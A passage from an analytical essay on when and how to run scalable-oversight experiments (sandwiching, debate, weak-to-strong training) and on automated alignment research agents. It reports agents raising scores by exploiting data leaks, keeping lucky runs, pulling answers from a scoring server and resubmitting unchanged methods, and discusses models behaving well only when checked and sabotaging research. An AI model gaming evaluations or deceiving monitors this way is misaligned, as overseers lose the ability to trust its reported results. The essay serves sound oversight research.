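Debate has the highest figure in the table, but it is only slightly better than chance, so the table is no reason to prefer debate to the other forms of oversight.

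The trends behind these estimates are more useful. In the main debate experiment, judges with greater general ability did better, while the debaters' ability made little difference. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that a specialised judge could cope with very persuasive debaters. It is less encouraging for human judges, who will not improve as models do. If stronger debaters neither help nor mislead them, their accuracy will stay roughly the same. The result is also weak evidence against the hope that debate only needs better debaters to work, though it rests on just 20 questions per dataset.

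In Backdoor Code, the attackers improved faster than the inspectors. Stronger attackers were better at writing backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. Much of the trend therefore reflects programming skill and should flatten once models nearly always produce working code, which a funder could not tell from the fitted line alone.

Extrapolating to a 400-point gap requires several assumptions:

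- The fitted lines continue beyond the tested models without levelling off.
- Chatbot Arena scores measure general ability well enough.
- A mistake at one stage does not make mistakes at later stages more likely.
- Models that deceive because a prompt told them to are a fair substitute for models that would do so by themselves.

The tested models scored between 1,103 and 1,377, a range of 274 points. Even if the weakest of them were the supervisor, a model 400 points above it would be 126 points above the strongest. Suppose a Guard wins half its games at a gap of 250 points. If the Houdini then gains one point in the game for each further point of general ability, the Guard will win 30 per cent of games at a gap of 400. If the Houdini gains two points, the Guard will win 15 per cent, and if the Houdini's rating levels off, the Guard will still win 50 per cent. We can't tell which will happen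 from data that stop at a gap of 250 points.

These estimates are too uncertain to serve as forecasts, but the method could help researchers choose the next experiment. A team that has tested a protocol on several pairs of models could predict its success on a stronger pair before running the test. Several correct predictions would support the premise that the trend continues, at least over the next few generations of models.

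### Whether models behave the same way unchecked

The remaining premise drew criticism before anyone had run a sandwiching experiment. In March 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, commented on a draft of Cotra's proposal.

Yudkowsky thought sandwiching could address the important problem of how to use a system more intelligent than its supervisors without letting it fool them. But he added that the system must be too weak to fool the experts who check the result, that it must not anticipate their check, and that researchers must not try too many times.

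This last condition matters because if a model can tell when experts will check its work, its good behaviour during checks is weak evidence of how it behaves otherwise. An honest model and one that is honest only when checked would both pass, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 however many answers the experts check. Bowkis and colleagues make a related point about training on tasks that people can supervise. Researchers can't directly measure whether good performance carries over to another task if they can't evaluate performance on it.

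Yudkowsky listed other conditions that might hold in an experiment but not later. The model might have been too weak to understand human psychology in detail, the researchers might have applied only a little optimisation, or the training and test situations might have been nearly identical. He wanted researchers to state such conditions when they reported a success. Doing so would take almost no effort and would show funders which conditions the next experiment should change.

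The two sides also disagreed about how models generalise. Cotra's draft said that some theoretical work assumes a model will learn whichever behaviour is worst for people among those that fit its training. Yudkowsky replied that this matched experience with machine learning so far. Cotra said that many alignment researchers thought such an outcome unlikely, and that they pointed to neural networks that generalise much as people would. She did not find their arguments especially compelling, but she was not confident either way. Good behaviour under expert checks is useful evidence about other cases if those researchers are right, but very weak evidence if Yudkowsky is right.

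He and Hubinger both had higher hopes for research into what happens inside models. They thought the main problem was that nobody knew how GPT-3 stored its medical knowledge or how to make it apply that knowledge. The researcher Rohin Shah added that if the people who give feedback can see how a model reasons, they can favour models that reach the right answer for the right reason. That would support the premise directly, because a model that answers well for good reasons should keep doing so when nobody checks.

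Cotra worried that training models to look good on the available tools would make the tools less reliable. Hubinger thought researchers could manage this risk as long as it came only from the training process, but that it would be too late once a model was actively trying to trick the tools.

Hubinger also doubted that sandwiching would teach researchers much. He expected people who tried to make GPT-3 give good medical advice to spend most of their time on engineering specific to medicine. He preferred to work directly on getting models to say what they know. Cotra replied that a useful finished model was only a sign that researchers had chosen a hard enough problem, and that they should skip the product engineering. She feared that a general call for honest models would lead people to correct mistakes that anyone could notice. Hubinger had not considered this and said it made him more convinced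 that her idea was good.

Neither critic argued against paying for such work. Yudkowsky said that if Open Philanthropy passed over a proposal in this area that looked as good as OpenAI's 2020 study on training models to summarise text from human feedback, he would approach other funders or perhaps have MIRI pay for it. He objected to treating success as proof that a method would work on much more capable systems. Cotra's case for the work did not require such proof. She hoped that researchers would meet serious problems while there was time to study them and models were still too weak to do catastrophic harm.

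### An 80 per cent prediction

When Cotra published her proposal, one commenter gave an 80 per cent probability that nobody could solve sandwiching across different fields without major conceptual progress. He compared sandwiching to the problem facing a business owner who needs a contract and a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. He argued that people have faced this problem for centuries, yet an owner who is also an expert in contract law still usually gets a better contract. He expected the most impressive demonstrations to avoid the hard part of the problem.

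Cotra agreed that conceptual progress might be necessary, but thought attempts at sandwiching could produce it as well as reveal the need for it. She also thought nobody knew whether the problem was fairly easy or very hard, because so few people had worked on it. The commenter also expected that failed attempts might lead to new ideas.

His prediction has no deadline, and people could argue about what counts as major progress, but it still affects how much weight a null result should get. Someone who accepts it should expect current protocols to fail even if a later version will succeed. With invented figures, a null result today might have a probability of 0.9 if the agenda will eventually work and 0.98 if it never will. The likelihood ratio is then 0.92, so a 0.4 probability that the agenda will work should fall only to 0.38. A success should prompt researchers to check whether expert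 knowledge leaked into the method or whether they solved an easier problem instead.

### Where experiments fit in a safety case

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, set out what a company would have to show before relying on debate. They consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The company trains the agent through debate beforehand and continues the training while the agent is in use.

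The safety case rests on four claims, and experiments could support each to a different extent.

| Claim | What experiments could show | What else the case needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has learned to play the debate game well | Further training brings little improvement, and the outputs look reasonable | Evidence that the agent has not left better strategies untried |
| Playing well means giving mostly correct answers | Human judges reach accurate verdicts in trial debates with known answers | A proof that the protocol works as intended, and evidence that small errors don't change its conclusions |
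| The error rate stays low during use | The continued training is set up correctly and happens often enough | A different argument for uses in which a few errors could do great harm |
| A low error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm | Little, since the evidence is mainly an analysis of possible attacks and a calculation | Assurance that errors in separate runs cannot add up |

Sandwiching experiments mainly bear on whether human judges are accurate enough, which is only one part of the claim about correct answers. Buhl and colleagues caution that accuracy in a field such as mathematics, where researchers know the answers, may not carry over to fields where they don't. They leave the evidence for stability blank because they are not yet sure how to support that claim. They also don't know how to show that an agent has tried all the strategies that training would reward, and they call this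 a major gap.

Sandwiching experiments would be more useful if they reported which questions judges consistently get wrong, as well as how many. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes by judges to cancel out over a long training run, so they worry mainly about systematic ones. If judges choose the wrong answer at random 20 per cent of the time, the right answer still earns four times as much reward as the wrong one. But if judges are right on 95 per cent of questions and always wrong about one kind of statistical argument, training will teach the agent to use that argument. The second group of judges may do more damage despite being more accurate on average.

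Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques". It also covers only low-stakes uses, in which a few bad actions can't do much harm. That restriction is a sensible response to the weak case for ruling an agenda in, because the company then has to show that the agent is usually right and that its errors, even at their worst, are tolerable, not that it behaves well every time.

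### Standards of proof for different decisions

A funder or company needs stronger evidence for a decision that is harder to reverse or would do more harm if wrong.

| Decision | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|
| Pause funding | More work with current models is unlikely to be worth its cost |
| Abandon the agenda | No reasonable version would work, even with much better AI help |
| Rely on the method | Its failures will stay within what this particular use can tolerate |

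A pause requires the least evidence. If another year of work costs $1 million and success would be worth $10 million, the work is worth funding only if its chance of success is above 10 per cent. A null result from a fair test, with no sign that stronger models do better, could easily lower the estimated chance below that, even if the idea might still be sound. The funder can resume later, although it may lose some of the team in the meantime.

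Abandoning an agenda also means giving up on what better models might make possible. A funder might give a protocol a 5 per cent chance of working with this year's models and a 30 per cent chance with models two years from now. If the costs are the same, the funder should pause the work but keep the agenda open. It should abandon the agenda only if it has a reason to expect failure that will still apply in two years, such as a human limit that no variant of the protocol avoids.

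Relying on a method requires much stronger evidence, including evidence about rare failures. Engels and colleagues mention that the United States requires nuclear reactors to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its oversight fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, a company would need about 30,000 independent tests without a failure. Correct verdicts on all 976 programming problems in the study by Elasky and colleagues would have shown only that the failure rate on similar problems was below about 0.3 per cent. Small failure rates matter more when a method is used repeatedly. A method with an independent 1 per cent chance of failing on each use is more likely than not to fail at least once in 69 uses.

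Even 30,000 successes would provide little evidence about models that behave differently when experts can't check them. A company would need other evidence about those models, perhaps from their internal workings, or would have to restrict them to uses where mistakes do little harm.

Safety specialists also object to the way AI researchers have adopted the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) contends that alignment safety cases mostly try to justify a system after its developers have built it, whereas established practice in safety-critical industries is to use the safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. By that standard, while a company is still designing a system, it should decide which errors its oversight has to catch, and then run sandwiching experiments on tasks where those errors occur.

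## Running experiments now or waiting for more capable models

A company designing a system needs evidence about oversight by a certain date. Many funders and researchers have no such deadline, so they can test a protocol on this year's models or wait for better ones.

### The case for starting early

Cotra's 2021 proposal was largely an argument against waiting. Engineers usually learn to do something new by building prototypes and improving them, and she thought alignment researchers should do the same with existing models.

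She expected this practice to teach researchers things they couldn't learn from theory, such as which people make good judges, how much training they need and how to combine their verdicts. Companies would probably work most of this out anyway. Learning it sooner matters most if powerful AI arrives soon, because there would be little time for trial and error. Researchers might also see mild deception in models too weak to do catastrophic harm.

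Cotra thought the field could grow quickly. Theoretical work on alignment often depends on an unusual kind of inspiration, but sandwiching mostly requires software engineering, managing paid participants and common sense. She guessed that a good software engineer could retrain in 6 to 12 months. Growth was slow at first. A reader who reviewed the proposal about 20 months later found that little sandwiching work had followed, although many people were by then training models with human feedback.

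### The case for waiting

The models may be too weak to help judges. Cotra conceded that this might make the more ambitious projects impossible for now, though she thought that could change within a couple of years. In the meantime, she recommended simpler work with human feedback.

Results can also become outdated. The null result that Michael and colleagues got with AI debaters held for only a year, until Khan and colleagues tested stronger debaters. A funder who had waited would not have been misled by it. Waiting may also make experiments cheaper, if AI agents can do much of the work.

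Several others Cotra consulted wanted experiments that tested a specific long-term solution instead, usually Christiano's. She replied that his ideas might look quite different within a year or two, and that few people understood them well enough to design a useful test without him. She also thought that checking long-term solutions accounted for between a third and three-quarters of the value of this work, so the rest did not depend on any particular solution.

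One commenter objected that working out practical details before knowing what to build is unproductive, especially if time is short. The history of debate research only partly supports this objection. Theorists produced the new protocols, but they were responding to obfuscated arguments, a problem that experiments had revealed without capable models.

Cotra was still fairly optimistic about sandwiching when she later wrote about how careless safety efforts could end in an AI takeover. She thought that carefully constructed versions of debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling could make a significant difference, and that sandwiching could test them.

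### Ord's argument about timing

The philosopher Toby Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published an essay in 2014 on when to work on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term potential. He gave one main reason to delay and four reasons to act early. All of them apply to oversight research:

- **Nearsightedness** favours delay. The further away a problem is, the harder it is to see what will help. A team might spend years perfecting debate for a kind of model that nobody ends up building.
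- **Course setting** favours acting early. If funders are backing the wrong agenda, they gain more by finding out now than in five years.
- **Self-improvement** favours acting early, because lasting skills pay off for longer. A team that learns to train judges can use that skill in every later experiment.
- **Growth** favours acting early. A researcher who trains two others this year adds more work over a decade than one who trains them in year nine.
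- **Serial depth** favours acting early when the stages of a project have to follow one another. Six years passed between the first description of obfuscated arguments and the test of prover-estimator debate with trained models, and twice as many researchers would not necessarily have halved that time.

Ord thought nearsightedness could plausibly make specific research worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, while early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He was least certain about serial depth. He generally advised doing more course setting, self-improvement and growth first, and more direct research on particular risks later. He made an exception for early research that helps with those aims, for example by showing which parts of a problem deserve attention.

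Under this analysis, the reason for running an experiment matters more than its subject. An experiment that only measures how accurate judges are with one pair of debaters is direct research, and nearsightedness is a strong argument against running it now. If the result could persuade a funder to move money from one agenda to another, the experiment is also course setting, which is a good reason to run it soon.

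The case for delay was stronger in 2014 than it is now. Ord relied on a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, so most of the risk seemed 25 to 35 years away. By 2026, his own median date for AI that transforms the world was 2038. With 12 years left instead of 25 or more, researchers can see more clearly what they will have to supervise, and investments in growth have less time to produce results.

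### A model of the choice

Some of Ord's considerations favor running experiments now and others favor waiting, and a simple calculation can show which matter most. Suppose a funder can pay for one test of a debate protocol, either now or in a year. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after seeing a result instead of before. On a scale where a completely reliable answer is worth 1, suppose the test is worth 0.3 now, because the debaters are weak, and 0.6 in a year. Let p be the probability that the funder has to decide before the later result arrives, which would make that result worthless.

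value of testing now = 0.3

value of waiting = 0.6 × (1 − p)

Waiting is the better choice only if p is below 0.5. It is worth 0.48 if p is 0.2, but only 0.24 if p is 0.6.

This version ignores anything the team learns from the early test that would improve later ones. The team might find that its instructions confuse people, or end up with a group of trained judges. Let c be the value of this carry-over if the decision is still open in a year:

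value of testing now = 0.3 + c × (1 − p)

| Carry-over (c) | Waiting wins only if p is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | Waiting never wins |

A funder who can afford both tests should ask how much the early one adds to the later one. If the later result replaces the earlier one, the early test adds 0.3 × p + c × (1 − p), where p is the chance of having to decide early and c is the carry-over from what the team learns. When p is 0.1, the first term is only 0.03, while a carry-over of 0.1 makes the second 0.09. When the decision is probably far off, the main reason to run an early test is therefore what it teaches the team.

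Acting on a result also takes time. Suppose a company will choose the training method for its next model in 15 months and would need six months to prepare for debate. It would have to start preparing by month 9, so a result that arrives in month 12 is worthless to it, even though the result comes before the decision. If p ignored preparation time, it would be 0 here and waiting would wrongly seem best. Instead, p should be the probability that the last useful moment to start acting comes before the later result. If the decision is equally likely to come in any month, preparation time lowers the value of both tests in the same proportion, so it favours neither.

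### Short and long timelines

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive give a rough upper limit on how long these decisions can stay open. Ord's March 2026 Forethought essay, *Broad Timelines*, collects several of these forecasts, although each forecaster defines the milestone differently.

- Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He gives a 10 per cent chance that it arrives within a year and a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 25 years.
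- Ord gives about a 20 per cent chance that transformative AI arrives within five years. His range from the 10th to the 90th percentile runs from 3 to 100 years.
- Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

In the simplest version of the model, none of these forecasts justifies testing now. Even Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, gives only a 10 per cent chance for the next year, far below the 50 per cent threshold. If one more year would double the value of the test, the funder should wait unless the early test has a lot of carry-over or a particular decision is due sooner.

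The choice of forecast matters more when the delay is longer. Suppose the debaters need four years to improve enough for a test to be worth 0.6. Under Kokotajlo's median, p is about 0.5, so the two options are about equal and any carry-over favours testing now. Under Ord's forecast, p is below 0.2, so waiting is worth at least 0.48. A carry-over of 0.2 would raise the value of testing now to about 0.46, making the choice close again. Erdil's forecast would presumably favour waiting even more.

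A decision can come long before any of these milestones. A company chooses oversight methods for each new model, so p may be close to 1 for its next release, while p may be close to 0 for a foundation deciding whether to support a research group for ten years. The two could agree about when powerful AI will arrive and still be right to choose differently.

In the model, a result is also worth the same however many other teams are working on the problem. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that extra work counts for more if AI arrives early, because fewer people will have had time to contribute. If the chance of solving a problem rises with the logarithm of the work done, the value of one more unit of work is inversely proportional to the total. An extra researcher-year then matters ten times as much when the total is 100 researcher-years as when it is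 1,000.

He compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away, using median estimates from a few colleagues. The early scenario was only 0.22 times as likely as the later one, but people could see 1.5 times more clearly what would help, and the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

Work on the early scenario therefore came out about three times as valuable. In a second model, where work today attracts more work in future, work on the later scenario was about 1.5 times as valuable. The individual estimates varied so much that swapping one person's for another's could reverse the conclusion. Still, the argument about the total amount of work applies to the choice between testing now and waiting. If other teams' results would reduce the value of next year's test from 0.6 to 0.3, waiting has no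 advantage even when p is 0.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a model from about 2022, also supports faster spending when timelines are short. At a medium level of difficulty, the best spending rate in the model is about 30 per cent of funders' capital a year if the median date for human-level AI is 2030, and about 10 per cent if it is 2050. The model allows research to lose value as AI methods change, but its inputs are guesses. It also treats research as a single quantity, so it can't show which experiments to run first.

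Uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive is a reason to prepare for several dates. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, Ord said that it was probably a decade away, but warned against treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. In the Forethought essay, he urged governments and academics to do more in case AI arrives early. He suspected that people who already work on AI risk make the opposite mistake and undervalue projects that take five years or more. After allowing for the chance that it finishes too late, a five-year programme to train judges and researchers would keep about 80 per cent of its value on Ord's forecast and somewhat less than half on Kokotajlo's.

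### The closing window

Waiting for more capable models can make sandwiching more informative only up to a point, because the design needs someone who can grade the model's work. A surgeon can grade a model's advice about knees as long as she knows more than the model. Once the model knows more, she is more likely to be the one who is wrong when they disagree.

Suppose the surgeon is right on 90 per cent of two-option questions and her mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The share of disagreements in which she is right is:

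e × (1 − m) ÷ [e × (1 − m) + m × (1 − e)]

where e is her accuracy and m is the model's. If the model is right 70 per cent of the time, she is right in about 79 per cent of their disagreements. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time, she is right in only about 32 per cent. A researcher who used her verdicts as the truth would then mark most of the disputed answers wrongly.

Sandwiching experiments on a given task are useful from when models become good enough to help judges until nobody can reliably mark the models' work. Kokotajlo's milestone is close to the point at which there would be almost no tasks left that experts could mark. He gives even odds that the milestone is reached by 2030.

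Results from 2026 show that models already far outperform some supervisors. On the questions that Carro and colleagues used, Gemini 3 Flash was right more than twice as often as the people in the main debate experiment, before either had seen a debate. That gap is easily large enough to test supervision, but it also means that anyone marking these answers from memory would have to be very well informed.

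These scores do not show that models have overtaken experts. The people in the study served as supervisors, and the researchers already had the right answers. Researchers can also still mark questions with known answers when models score highly on them. Elasky and colleagues could check programs automatically, and this would still work if the models became better programmers than any person. The time left to run experiments is shrinking fastest for work that only expert judgment can assess, such as medical advice for an unusual patient or a plan for a research project. Short questions with definite answers are weak evidence of how models compare with experts on such work. Experts can also often recognise a mistake in work they could not have produced themselves.

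Cotra suggested ways to continue these experiments once models outperform the experts. In her example of choosing shares, researchers could give both financial analysts and ordinary people the best available AI help, then see whether the two groups train equally good models. They could also compare a model trained on analysts' feedback with one trained on how the shares performed over a year. Or they could build tools that show why a model made its choices.

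These substitutes are slower or less certain than an expert with an answer key. The comparison based on hindsight needs a year of market data, and two assisted groups could agree because the same AI help misled them both. Cotra was also uneasy about relying on outcomes in the long run, since a very capable system might tamper with the instruments that measure them. She thought researchers could do most of the development while ordinary sandwiching still worked, because methods that succeeded in many fields and with many kinds of supervisor would probably keep working after it stopped. Even if she was wrong about that, mistakes in a method are likely to be easier to find while experts can still point them out.

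Researchers can also keep experimenting on older models, if they remain available. These experiments could still reveal faults in a protocol, but would provide less and less evidence about the newest models.

### What keeps its value

The parts of an experiment age at different rates.

| Product | Why it loses value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score for one model | A better model replaces the one in the test | The 2023 result for AI debaters, which looked out of date a year later |
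| Dataset | Models get nearly every question right, or someone finds a flaw | QuALITY, which researchers used for debate in 2022 and again in 2026 |
| Trained judges | They leave, or the task changes | The 16 judges whom Parrish and colleagues selected from 32 candidates |
| Method | A cheaper or more reliable one replaces it | Comparing a protocol with open consultancy |
| Failure analysis | A new protocol removes the cause | Obfuscated arguments, which theorists were still working on in 2026 |

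Researchers can keep even a score useful for longer. If they test several models of increasing capability, later teams can add new models and see whether the trend continues. If they publish the transcripts, others can still look for the reasons behind a result once the models are obsolete.

In the timing model, these differences determine c. A large trial that produces only one model's accuracy has almost no carry-over, so it should usually wait unless a decision is coming soon. A project that trains judges, writes new questions and studies failures has much more carry-over. A team can also split a project, using this year to train judges, collect help written by experts and run small pilots with current debaters, and leaving the large trial until better debaters are available.

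## How automated alignment researchers change the value of experiments

Postponing a large trial may also make it much cheaper, because AI agents can now do some of the work. An automated alignment researcher is an agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human direction. Anthropic published two studies of such agents in 2026, and both affect what funders should pay people to do.

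### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In the April study, Wen and colleagues automated research on weak-to-strong generalisation. A model with 0.5 billion parameters compared pairs of chatbot replies and labelled one in each pair as better. The automated researchers' task was to find a way to train a 4-billion-parameter model on those labels. Both were open Qwen models, small enough that each training run took less than two hours.

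Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent worked in an isolated environment without the true labels and could submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The agents shared their findings on a forum and could reuse each other's code. They reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 agent-hours. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

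Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as changing the weight of some training examples. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that agents without such suggestions quickly settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score. A fixed workflow also made the agents less effective, because it led them to start full training runs before testing their ideas in smaller experiments.

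Some of the resulting methods are simple. One trained the strong model first on the half of the examples that the weak model had labelled most confidently, then on all of them, and reached a PGR of 0.68. The researchers say that understanding and checking the agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have.

The agents had advantages over the people they were compared with. The two researchers spent a week tuning existing methods, while the agents started from the researchers' code, could invent new methods and worked for 800 hours. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test. Their score of 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high, though this tuning alone is unlikely to explain such a large lead.

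### From small models to a production model

The researchers then applied two of the agents' best ideas to maths and coding tasks, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The best idea reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the human score. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's judgements before training, and these were much poorer for code.

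The idea they tried on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, raised its score by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The Decoder's article *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the effect had vanished in production, which overstates what a single trial can show. Anthropic's summary says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but the more detailed account by Wen and colleagues says the method had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models.

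Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge. They had prompted it to choose between two replies with a single letter, and the resulting preferences were too weak to correct the labels. Having it reason before choosing might have worked better. The null result therefore seems to come more from how the idea was implemented than from the idea itself, but confirming this would require running the better test. For now, the study is good evidence that agents can find methods for these small models, but very little evidence that the methods will improve a production model.

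The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Some used accidental patterns in the data that gave away the answers, some kept only their luckiest training runs, and some extracted answers from the scoring server. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught. They had not predicted any of these tactics, and when they closed one loophole the agents found others.

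A common safeguard also failed on maths and code. Wen and colleagues had set aside test questions from a different source or level of difficulty, but methods that exploited patterns in the data scored well on those too. They therefore recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August) describes agents that tried to train bad behaviour out of small open models. The paper covers ten failures, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

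The researchers took more care over the score this time. They measured each failure with three to five public benchmarks and calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed. They combined these figures with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero overall, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 53 per cent. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities and kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents.

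The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26 per cent for sycophancy to 96 per cent for reward hacking. On the hidden benchmarks, the agents' top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each on proposals. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

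This comparison also favours the agents, because they could revise their ideas after every result, while people submitted an idea without seeing how it performed. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's abilities. Someone who had seen how their idea performed might have corrected the problem in an afternoon.

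The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods each had a measurement error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would on average be about 8 points too high. The comparison also depends on whether it uses average or best results. According to Anthropic's summary of the August study, the agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap on deception across several runs, while the six human ideas averaged 20 per cent. But the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

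The difference in cost is harder to dispute. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Excluding graphics processors, five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, the same as 6.4 hours of a researcher's time. Giving the agents human ideas to start from made no detectable difference to their results. But all the agents had read the published literature first, so this does not show that they could manage without human ideas.

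The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap, close to the released model's 72 per cent. But the agents were optimising the same automated audit that supplied the final score, so this result is weaker evidence of real improvement than the scores on hidden benchmarks.

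### Clear scores and scarce measures

Once agents can easily try hundreds of methods, the hard part is deciding what they should optimise. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. The August study supports this, because when agents optimised a single benchmark, their improvements did not generalise.

Automated researchers can test many methods at low cost, which also changes how strongly a positive result supports a method. If a useless method has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck, seven or eight out of 150 useless methods will pass on average. A pass by the best of them is therefore almost no evidence that it works. Testing that method on new data brings the chance of a lucky pass back down to 5 per cent, provided the new data do not share a flaw with the old. A funder with $100,000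 for automated research might therefore do well to spend more of it on new test sets than on further searching.

Agents will reduce the cost of some oversight agendas more than others. Suppose a weak-to-strong study and a debate study each cost $100,000. Agents can do all the work in the first, but $40,000 of the second study's budget pays for human judges. If agents cut the cost of everything else by 90 per cent, the weak-to-strong study will cost $10,000 and the debate study $46,000. Replacing the human judges with models would cut the cost further, but Carro and colleagues found that people and AI judges responded to debates quite differently.

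Funders could easily come to favour work that agents can score. A lower cost is a good reason to run more weak-to-strong experiments, but it does not make the agenda more likely to work on models whose answers no expert can check. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks because the benchmarks make success measurable. They contrast these failures with scalable oversight, which they describe as hard to supervise.

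### Work that can wait and work that can't

Tuning settings, repeating an experiment on another model and comparing known methods are routine once someone has built a trustworthy test. If no decision is due soon, a team can leave much of this work until agents can do it more cheaply. People can then work on problems that do not yet have a clear score. This strengthens the case for postponing large trials that need no human participants.

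Research agents also keep much fuller records than people usually do. If a training run fails because its updates grow too large, a search program that receives only the low score may abandon the idea, but an agent that reads the log can recognise the instability, change the settings and try again. The log therefore helps show whether the idea or the implementation failed. It also records how many attempts came before a success, which published papers often leave out.

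In the August study, the agents had to describe each method in a short paper before they saw its result, and they could not change the paper afterwards. This is a form of preregistration, applied to 1,601 methods. The complete record was too long for people to realistically read, so the researchers had another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 look for cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score.

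If the monitor caught only half of the cheating, the true share was nearly 5 per cent. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and Anthropic's summary warns that future models might not reveal cheating in their written reasoning, as these agents usually did. Supervising research agents is therefore already a practical problem. For example, a company that wants agents to test debate needs to know whether it can trust the results they report. An experiment on whether people can find mistakes in agents' research would be useful now, even if models never become too capable for experts to check.

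### Errors that reviewers do not notice

In May 2026, between the two Anthropic studies, Bowkis and colleagues argued that automated alignment research could produce a convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessment even if no agent tried to sabotage it. They focus on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy because it is difficult to write down what makes an answer right, but people judge it reliably. Deciding what an honesty test on one model implies about its successor is also fuzzy, and people may be consistently wrong about it.

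Another such task is combining many results into one probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Correlated errors complicate this in human research too, but agents can make the problem worse because they share weights, training data and habits, and can produce far more papers than people can compare. Bowkis and colleagues also list dividing resources between research directions as one of these tasks, so a funder who relies on agents to choose an agenda would be giving them that task.

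Training on human approval can hide errors as well as remove them. Suppose a body of research contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. Suppose also that training eliminates each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch it.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Errors reviewers catch | Errors they miss |
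|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After training | 5 | 45 | 9 | 41 |

The number of errors reviewers find has fallen by more than 80%, so the research looks much better to them, but the number they miss has fallen by less than 20%.

Some mistakes may also be unlike any that a person would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that puts a test for scheming in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Few reviewers would think to check for this, though one who did could fix it in seconds.

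Other sciences recover from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until new experiments and Einstein's theory changed their minds. In alignment, researchers might not discover that a safety assessment was wrong until they have deployed a dangerous model, so they can't rely on correcting the mistake afterwards.

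Scalable oversight might help, but Bowkis and colleagues think current protocols are poorly suited to this work. Debate breaks a claim into steps of a deductive argument, whereas a safety assessment has to combine uncertain and correlated estimates. Experts will also disagree about some of the smaller questions. Breaking up the task helps only if people judge those questions more accurately than the original one.

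Their paper explains how undetected errors could arise but does not measure how common they are. The errors it cites from current models, such as cheating on impossible coding tasks, are ones people have noticed. That is a reason to measure how many errors reviewers miss before handing much of the research to automated researchers.

### Carlsmith's case for automated experiments

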